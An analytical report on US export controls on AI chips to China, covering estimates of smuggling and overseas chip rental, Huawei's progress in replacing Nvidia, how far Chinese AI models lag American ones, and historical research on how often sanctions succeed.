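Companies that expect a restriction can stock up before it takes effect. The AI Diffusion Rule gave them four months to prepare. During that period, in March 2025, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The increase shows how much a deadline may speed up orders. It does not measure a Chinese stockpile, because Malaysia was building its own data centres and the figures do not identify the final users.

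The figures for stockpiling are therefore much weaker than those for the other routes. The effect of stockpiling should fade as chips age, although IFP finds that developers have kept using older generations to train frontier models for roughly four years. The November 2026 rule took effect within days of its release, so companies had little time to stockpile once they knew its exact terms, but they had expected a rule like it for months.

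Nvidia could also keep selling to China by designing chips that complied with the rules. The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS dropped the data-speed limit and relied on performance instead. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the package that included this change as closing loopholes. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has much less computing power but fast memory.

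China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the April 2025 licence requirement, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on peak computing speed. Each H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed, so the total represents roughly 1.5 million H20s. The unit understates what the H20s could do because it ignores memory, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users.

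The low threshold still made computing power expensive for Chinese buyers. They paid about $82,000 for enough H20s to match the computing power of one H100, while Epoch uses a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100. Some of the extra money went toward memory, but a buyer who mainly wanted computing power for training got about a third as much per dollar.

### Smuggling through third countries

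The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that smugglers could bring China thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. The forecast was based on simulations of the two most promising smuggling routes and assumed that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would keep about the same enforcement budget. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total much higher, at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired that year.

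The table compares this with estimates from Epoch and a ChinaTalk analyst, converted to H100-equivalents. Under each model, the true figure has a 90 per cent chance of falling within the range in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total for both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
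| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, had gone missing or left legal supply chains for China, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then divided the result by the share of smuggling it expected investigators and journalists to discover.

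The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators discover. If 200,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a discovery rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch took its middle value of 25 per cent partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch's other method starts from the sellers inside China. Following CNAS, Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, then added an allowance for buyers who deal with smugglers directly. The median estimate for the two years is 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

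Averaging the two methods' results produced the headline estimate of 660,000 and a narrower range than either method gives alone, although both include some of the same cases. Epoch modelled the sellers much as CNAS had, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, so the rough agreement in the table is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

Two unproven cases make up almost 90 per cent of the 282,000. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees at the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that redirected them to China. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million of servers to China. By comparison, the plea deal in a case against the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips.

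The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg, whose reporting Epoch relies on, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but the inventory gap does not show where they went. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US policymakers are scrutinising the company. The smuggling allegation remains unproven, and Epoch's range for the case starts at zero.

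Trade statistics provide a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because selling these chips is legal inside China, so a smuggler has less reason to deceive Chinese customs than Malaysian customs. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, and trade records can differ for reasons other than smuggling. But Malaysia is only one route, so the figure fits comfortably within Epoch's range.

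Tighter rules also increased demand for smuggled chips. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Wu and Olcott (2025) drew on sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people with direct knowledge of the deals to trace at least $1 billion of chips that entered China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. The most popular was the B200, which is newer and much faster than the H20.

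### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies may have obtained at least as much computing power by renting chips abroad as by smuggling them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. These are roughly equivalent to 34,000 H100s, about 45 times the limit in the new rule. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity for five to seven years.

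Some companies carried their data abroad to use chips there. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built models in local data centres and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Large American cloud providers own about 16 million, and the paper estimates how many could be left after American AI developers have rented their share. The upper figure is therefore the most Chinese firms could rent, and there is no evidence that they rent close to that many.

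The upper figure, 9 million H100-equivalents rented by Chinese firms, is implausible if two other estimates are roughly right. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access to reach about 2.7 million. A companion ChinaTalk article counts the work that Chinese AI companies do instead of the chips they have, and reaches 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the second admits to a good deal of guesswork.

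A better estimate would need information from the cloud companies, which do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk argues for rules requiring them to identify their customers, as banks must.

### Bad controls or bad enforcement

Critics of the controls have a strong case on leakage. By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, with a range of about a fifth to more than half. These figures exclude the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

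The reversals may have done more lasting damage. Chip controls depend on manufacturers, cloud companies and the governments of transit countries. They have less reason to spend money on checks if Washington may drop the rule within months, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 restriction. The H200 decision also weakened the security argument for the controls. Epoch estimates that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and since January 2026 BIS has been able to license the same chips for sale to China.

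Defenders reply that controls need only make compute scarcer, more expensive and slower to get. The H20 prices support their case, as do black-market prices, which Epoch finds can reach 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. About 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Epoch's trade data. American companies would probably have bought the most chips even without the controls, so the controls do not account for the whole gap.

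Rental prices, however, suggest that older AI chips were not scarce in China. In 2024 small Chinese cloud companies charged around $6 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips, compared with $10 in the United States, according to TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*. Scarce chips should cost more to rent. But a frontier developer needs thousands of new chips in one place, and such large clusters could have been scarce even while small servers were cheap.

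Gan's model of the response window, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, gives a rough estimate of how much the leaks reduced the delay. Without the third of their compute that smugglers supplied, Chinese developers would have done research about 18 per cent more slowly and taken about a month longer to catch up with a leader that had stopped. That is a small gain from stopping all smuggling, though the model's inputs are guesses and it leaves out the effect on how many users a company can serve.

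Much of the leakage was also legal. The H20s and the lowest estimate of rented compute add up to 890,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. Better policing could not have stopped them without new rules, which came late. BIS first restricted remote access four years after the chip controls began. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington was asking Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Washington did not restore a licence requirement there until 20 months later.

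Enforcement of the existing rules was also weak. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies 11 smuggling tactics across four stages, from buying the chips to moving them through other countries, and concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect. Responsibility for the latest rule is also unclear. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

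Random inspections would be the best way to find out how far enforcement is to blame. By the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, or around 4 million H100-equivalents, had gone to countries other than the United States and China. If all the smuggled chips came from those countries, Epoch's range implies that between 7 and 40 per cent of their compute is missing. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen chips from many different buyers would be enough to distinguish 7 per cent from 40. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed shows that such checks are possible, but investigators already suspect Megaspeed, so that count can't be used to estimate the average share missing across buyers.

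If data centres apply for the new licences by February, BIS will have its first official count of how much compute Chinese firms rent. If exports to the five countries then fall while exports to their neighbours rise by the same amount, smugglers and renters have moved, which would count against controls that work country by country. If China's total supply falls and the price of a B200 rises there relative to elsewhere, the earlier leakage was mostly a failure of enforcement. But if legal loopholes close, inspectors find few missing chips and Chinese developers still get the compute they need from Chinese-made chips, stricter enforcement of chip sales would not help.

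## How far China has replaced foreign AI chips

The loopholes in US chip controls will matter less if Chinese factories can make the chips themselves. Chinese chipmakers have taken much of their home market from Nvidia since 2024. But they still produce only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Chinese developers train their best models mainly on Nvidia chips.

### How a ban can help its target

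Domestic substitution is the replacement of restricted imports with a country's own products. An export ban can speed it up by removing a foreign competitor. Chinese companies that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to accept slower local chips with less mature software. When they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, local makers have customers even if their own chips are poor. The shortage also gives the government a security reason to subsidize chip factories and steer buyers towards local products. Sales and subsidies pay for engineers and production lines, which make the next chips better.

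Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. At its 2025 conference Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Chinese chipmakers also have guaranteed demand. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* links to reports that Beijing has added local AI chips to an approved procurement list and drafted a $295 billion plan for data centres with 80 per cent Chinese chips.

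Software can improve in the same way. Nvidia's CUDA programming tools became good partly because AI companies pushed the chips to their limits and exposed the faults. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Geopolitechs also describes customers getting used to local suppliers and programmers getting used to local software. If that happens, Nvidia might not win its customers back even after the ban ends.

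This process can fail at the last step, because a chipmaker can use money to improve its chips only if it can get the machines and parts it needs. US controls restrict those too. A ban on chip sales therefore encourages Chinese production, while the controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit it.

### What market share measures

Estimates of who supplies China's AI chips measure different things, so the rows below do not form a single trend. The figures for Nvidia before the controls and for Huawei's share in the Bernstein rows come from ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The June forecast comes from Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). The IDC shares come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), and the remaining figures come from Tom's Hardware.

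| Estimate | What it covers | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive | Before the controls | Nvidia about 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2024 | Nvidia 66% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | Nvidia 40% | Huawei about the same |
| TrendForce | Chips shipped in 2025 | Nvidia 55% | Huawei 20% |
| IDC | Data-centre chips shipped in the first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28% |
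| Bernstein forecast | 2026 | Nvidia 8% | Huawei about 50% |
| TrendForce forecast, June | AI servers in 2026 | All foreign makers 21% | All Chinese makers 79% |
| TrendForce forecast, August | AI accelerators | Not given | All Chinese makers 90% |

All the estimates show Nvidia losing market share in China, but they otherwise vary widely. Bernstein's and TrendForce's figures for Huawei's 2025 share differ by about 20 percentage points. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put Chinese makers' combined share above half by July.

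Nvidia's current share is especially uncertain. Huang called it "zero" in May 2026, when the company had made no official shipments to Chinese customers that year, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of the year. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products these were. Some of the chips may have been smuggled. Huang also had reason to give a low figure, because he was arguing that the controls had given Huawei a $50 billion market.

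Huawei has since claimed that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, though it conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half, when Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, contradict the claim. It could still be true for later months, because Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent in a year while Huawei's had risen from a little over 300,000.

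Even an accurate figure for the local share of chips would be a weak measure of substitution. Suppose a country buys 95 foreign chips and 5 local ones, then a ban stops all imports while local production doubles. The local share rises from 5 to 100 per cent, but the country now buys 10 chips instead of 100.

IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and expects shipments for the whole year to grow by 19 per cent, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 from the first half of 2025, and Huawei's rose by about half as much. Other makers made up the rest of Nvidia's decline, including Alibaba's chip division, with 7 per cent of the market, and Cambricon, with 5 per cent.

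Unit counts also don't reflect differences in computing power between chips. Epoch's production estimates for 2026 imply that the average Huawei chip has 59% of the peak computing speed of an H100, so Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, but about 1.5 million if they were all B200s. Nvidia may therefore have supplied anywhere from less than a third to more than four times the computing power that Huawei did.

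### Total output and the speed of each chip

The table compares the two companies' worldwide output and main products, using Epoch AI's estimates. A PFLOP here means a thousand trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip | 2 PFLOPS (Ascend 950) | 13.5 PFLOPS (B300) |
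| Memory speed | 4 terabytes per second (Ascend 950DT) | 8 terabytes per second (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | 224 million (Rubin) |

Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6 per cent if every uncertainty in Epoch's estimate turns out in Huawei's favour. Other Chinese makers would not change this much. Even if they doubled the 4 per cent figure, the total would be less than 8 per cent of Nvidia's.

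Huawei does better on memory speed per dollar. Epoch assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would make the two chips equal on this measure. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer users, which helps explain why some analysts told AP that the Ascend 950 is roughly comparable to the H200, although it does only about half as many operations per second as an H100. But the price Epoch assumes for the 950DT may already be too low. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

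### Yield, memory and tools

Huawei's first problem is that China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the densest chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's new chips, uses older machines and repeats the patterning step several times. This is slower and more expensive, and SMIC's chips still have about half the transistor density of TSMC's. Epoch does not expect Chinese-made replacements for the advanced machines until after 2030.

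A designer can make up for low density with a larger piece of silicon, called a die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that work (the yield) is

Y = exp(−DA)

Epoch assumes for illustration that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chip dies work. At the same defect density, the yield would be 18 per cent for a 665 mm² die and 35 per cent for a 400 mm² die. The larger is roughly the die size of the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and the smaller is roughly that of the Ascend 950. Huawei could get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer by making the dies smaller. That would explain why the next chip on Huawei's roadmap was less powerful than its best existing one, as the Council on Foreign Relations noticed.

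High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, is an even tighter limit in 2026. The Chinese company CXMT is only starting to make it in quantity. Epoch estimates how Huawei will equip this year's 1.5 million chips with HBM.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
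| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

By this estimate, a third of the chips counted as Chinese depend on foreign memory. The share was higher in 2025. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so part of Huawei's gain in market share that year depended on foreign parts. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM just before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, although its figures for smuggled memory are speculative because they are based on unexplained revenue at two distributors.

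If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production this year. Huawei's published plans do not include more of these chips, but a shortage could change those plans. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million two years earlier.

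As memory becomes less scarce, the speed of each chip will matter more. Epoch expects the gap in peak speed to widen from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, assuming that Huawei's performance quadruples over two generations. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) use a newer roadmap with a target of a sevenfold gain, but still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

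In the long term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei reports that the technique increased density by 54 per cent on a phone chip. It plans to use LogicFolding in an AI chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack denser layers.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His claim fits Epoch's estimate of a four-year lag in chip speed. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan looks at whole systems instead and finds that the "effective gap is narrowing".

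### Linking many weak chips

Huawei compensates for its slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026.

Matching the combined peak speed of 72 Nvidia B300s takes 486 Huawei Ascend 950s. The number needed in practice may be higher because the chips lose time exchanging data. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei's 8,192-chip system has fast connections between neighbouring chips, but messages between distant chips share links that can become congested. This design suits models that divide their work among many specialised parts and send small messages between them. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well it handles other work.

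This approach also uses more electricity. Even if an Ascend 950 used half as much power as a B300, the 486 chips would need 3.4 times as much as Nvidia's 72, before counting the additional switches and optical connections. Those parts also take up space and break down. Linking many chips can make up for their lower speed where power is plentiful, but it worsens the shortage of chips and memory.

Software adds to the difficulty. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Running a trained model is easier. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model for Ascend chips and plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

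### Why so few H200s reached China

Washington has been able to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China since January 2026, but few have reached the mainland. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible in July. Bessent attributed this to a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers as China tries to develop its own chips.

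Beijing was considering letting Chinese companies buy 200,000 Nvidia chips, less than half of what they had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). This means they had requested more than 400,000. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Together, they had received less than 5 per cent of the total requested.

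The Chinese government caused much of the difference by approving imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to put them but lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were lying idle there by November. If that number is right, a lack of permission to use the chips was a bigger problem than a lack of orders.

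In November, Nvidia's acting head, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Low sales after that date are therefore not evidence of low Chinese demand.

Beijing gave up computing power in the short run to protect its own chipmakers. Huawei cannot meet the demand for its chips, so most H200s would have added to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales this year, but they would have kept Chinese programmers working with CUDA. This also weakens Huang's case for selling to China, because American sales would do little to reduce Huawei's current output, although they might slow the improvement of its software.

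### How much the controls caused

China wanted its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, a year before the United States restricted sales to the company. But if Huang's figure of 95 per cent is even roughly right, Chinese makers still had very little of the AI chip market when the controls began.

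The first export controls did not quickly end China's reliance on foreign AI chips. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about 1 million chips to China, mostly versions designed to comply with the rules, while Huawei made about 200,000, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's production then rose to 800,000 in 2025 and an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. The rise coincided with restrictions that Washington and then Beijing placed on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists Beijing's promotion of local chips and its import approvals as causes alongside the American controls.

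Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip development "correlates highly" with stronger controls. This correlation is weak evidence that the controls caused the development, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Nvidia's sales rose from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to an estimated 5.9 million in 2026. Chinese makers would probably have grown in those years even without controls, though from a much smaller base.

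The H200 decision is a better test of whether the American ban alone was protecting Huawei. When Washington lifted part of the ban, Beijing kept most of the chips out, so by 2026 Chinese policy was enough to protect the market. But Beijing had seen Washington cut off supplies and had reason to expect it again. The American controls probably caused much of the shift in market share by convincing Chinese buyers and officials that they could not rely on Nvidia. They caused less of the growth in Chinese output, which the restrictions on lithography and memory limited.

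### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to their American counterparts than Chinese chips are. Estimates of the models' lag range from weeks to eight months, partly because they use different tests.

| Evidence | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Average on Epoch AI's capabilities index | Since 2023 | 7 months (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 8 months |
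| DeepSeek's own choice of tests for V4 | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Some analysts' view of Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Weeks |
| Time Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match one closed American model | December 2026 | 93 days |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave DeepSeek V4 nine tests, including two that were not public. It then estimated each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the resulting ability scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high as DeepSeek V4's.

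The gap was small on familiar tests and large on less familiar ones. In one mathematics competition, GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 96. On CAISI's private programming test, the scores were 78 and 44 per cent. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that favoured V4 or trained the model to do well on well-known ones. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

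The Beijing company Moonshot AI reopened the argument in July 2026 when it announced Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that "China has caught up in frontier AI" (quoted in Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the US to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but beat Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time, on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

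The Chinese model Kimi K3 was much weaker than the top American models at carrying out cyberattacks. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested this in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A government worried about military uses should give this gap more weight than a general average.

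In the newest evidence, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a widely used index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Epoch AI finds that among models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi and DeepSeek, the best have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The best estimate for late 2026 therefore seems to be a lag of three to five months on general tests, and a longer one on cyberattacks and unfamiliar programming tasks. The lag behind the models American companies use internally may be longer still.

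Stanford University's AI Index went further in April, finding that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" because the leading American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). It also found that the two countries had traded the lead since early 2025, whereas an American model has led Epoch AI's index throughout. A small difference in score can still take months to make up, especially on tests where the best models are close to the maximum.

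### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese models lag by only a few months mainly because their developers are not limited to Chinese chips. According to The Straits Times, developers still train their leading models largely on Nvidia chips, including smuggled and rented ones, and rely more on domestic chips to run them. Hugging Face reports that developers have begun to train some models on domestic chips, but the short lag is not yet evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training frontier models.

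Local chips still help with training indirectly, because running models on Ascend chips frees Nvidia chips for research. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend chips would have the peak speed of about 80,000 H100s, so even a company that never trained a model on Huawei's hardware could benefit a lot from using it.

The chip shortage also gave Chinese developers a reason to make better use of each chip. Many then published their models and methods, so other developers could build on the results without repeating the experiments. American companies can study them too. Publishing may also help Huawei, since developers who make their designs public have less reason to hide them from a chip supplier.

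Chinese developers may also learn directly from American models. In a method called distillation, a developer trains its own model to reproduce a stronger model's answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. DW reports accusations of intellectual property theft against Chinese companies, but these do not show how much of their progress came from copying. If followers get most of their progress from the leader, which is an assumption of Gan's model, tighter chip controls would lengthen the lag only slightly unless American companies also made their models harder to copy.

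## Statistical studies and past cases of sanctions and export controls

The American chip controls began only in 2022 and cover one industry, so on their own they are weak evidence of how such measures usually end. Governments have used sanctions for much longer, and researchers have collected more than a thousand cases. Their estimates of the success rate range from 4 to 56 per cent, mainly because they disagree about what counts as success.

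### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed is 34 per cent. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the country imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9, which requires at least a 3 on each scale. Sanctions succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts to destabilise a government but only 20 per cent of attempts to weaken a rival's military.

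Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five, or 4 per cent of all the cases. He found no meaningful concession in eight of the others, classed six as trade disputes and could not decide on three. He attributed the remaining 18 to military force, including invasions, threats and coups. Rhodesia's white minority government, for example, withstood sanctions for ten years and sought terms only after guerrillas had gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid.

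Pape credits sanctions only if nothing else explains the concession better, so a case in which economic and military pressure both mattered usually counts against sanctions. In the exchange that led to Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, Elliott replied that the original study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape's judgements are also open to dispute. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians stress American financial pressure on the pound. He also re-examined only the cases the original study had counted as successes, so his recount could lower the success rate but not raise it.

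*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents a larger dataset of 1,412 cases, of which 388 were still running or had an unknown outcome. The success rate depends heavily on the definition used, so the table shows it under three definitions.

| What counts as a success | Unresolved cases count as failures | Resolved cases only |
|---|---|---|
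| The target gives in, at least partly | 27% | 38% |
| The sender achieves more of its goals than the target | 32% | 44% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 41% | 56% |

The choice of cases also matters. Nearly half of these cases are trade disputes, which Pape excludes because a government that bargains over tariffs isn't giving up a political goal. The cases also aren't independent. Of the 186 non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005, 71 came from a single campaign in which the United States threatened countries that had joined the International Criminal Court.

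The Global Sanctions Data Base is the largest collection of sanctions that governments imposed, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Using an earlier version, The New York Times (2022) reported that governments imposing sanctions fully achieved about 35 per cent of their stated goals and at least partly achieved about half. The database's success ratings are based on official documents and announcements, and may overstate success because a government that wants to end an expensive policy has a reason to say it worked.

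Defending human rights is the most common goal of sanctions. According to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, about 40 per cent of the 455 cases with this goal ended in full or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure. The other 40 per cent are still in place. Counting only the cases that have ended raises the success rate to about two thirds.

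### When a threat is enough

Datasets of imposed sanctions leave out the cases in which a threat was enough. A target that would give in once sanctions hurt has good reason to give in when threatened, so the sanctions that are imposed fall disproportionately on targets that have already decided to hold out.

Morgan and colleagues' data include 567 cases that never went beyond a threat, and the target gave in or settled in 262 of them, or 46 per cent. Governments imposed sanctions in the other 845 cases, and the target gave in or settled in 314, or 37 per cent. The gap is smaller than the theory might suggest, and it may exist partly because governments threaten more readily over small matters. Neither figure includes governments that never took a forbidden step because they expected sanctions.

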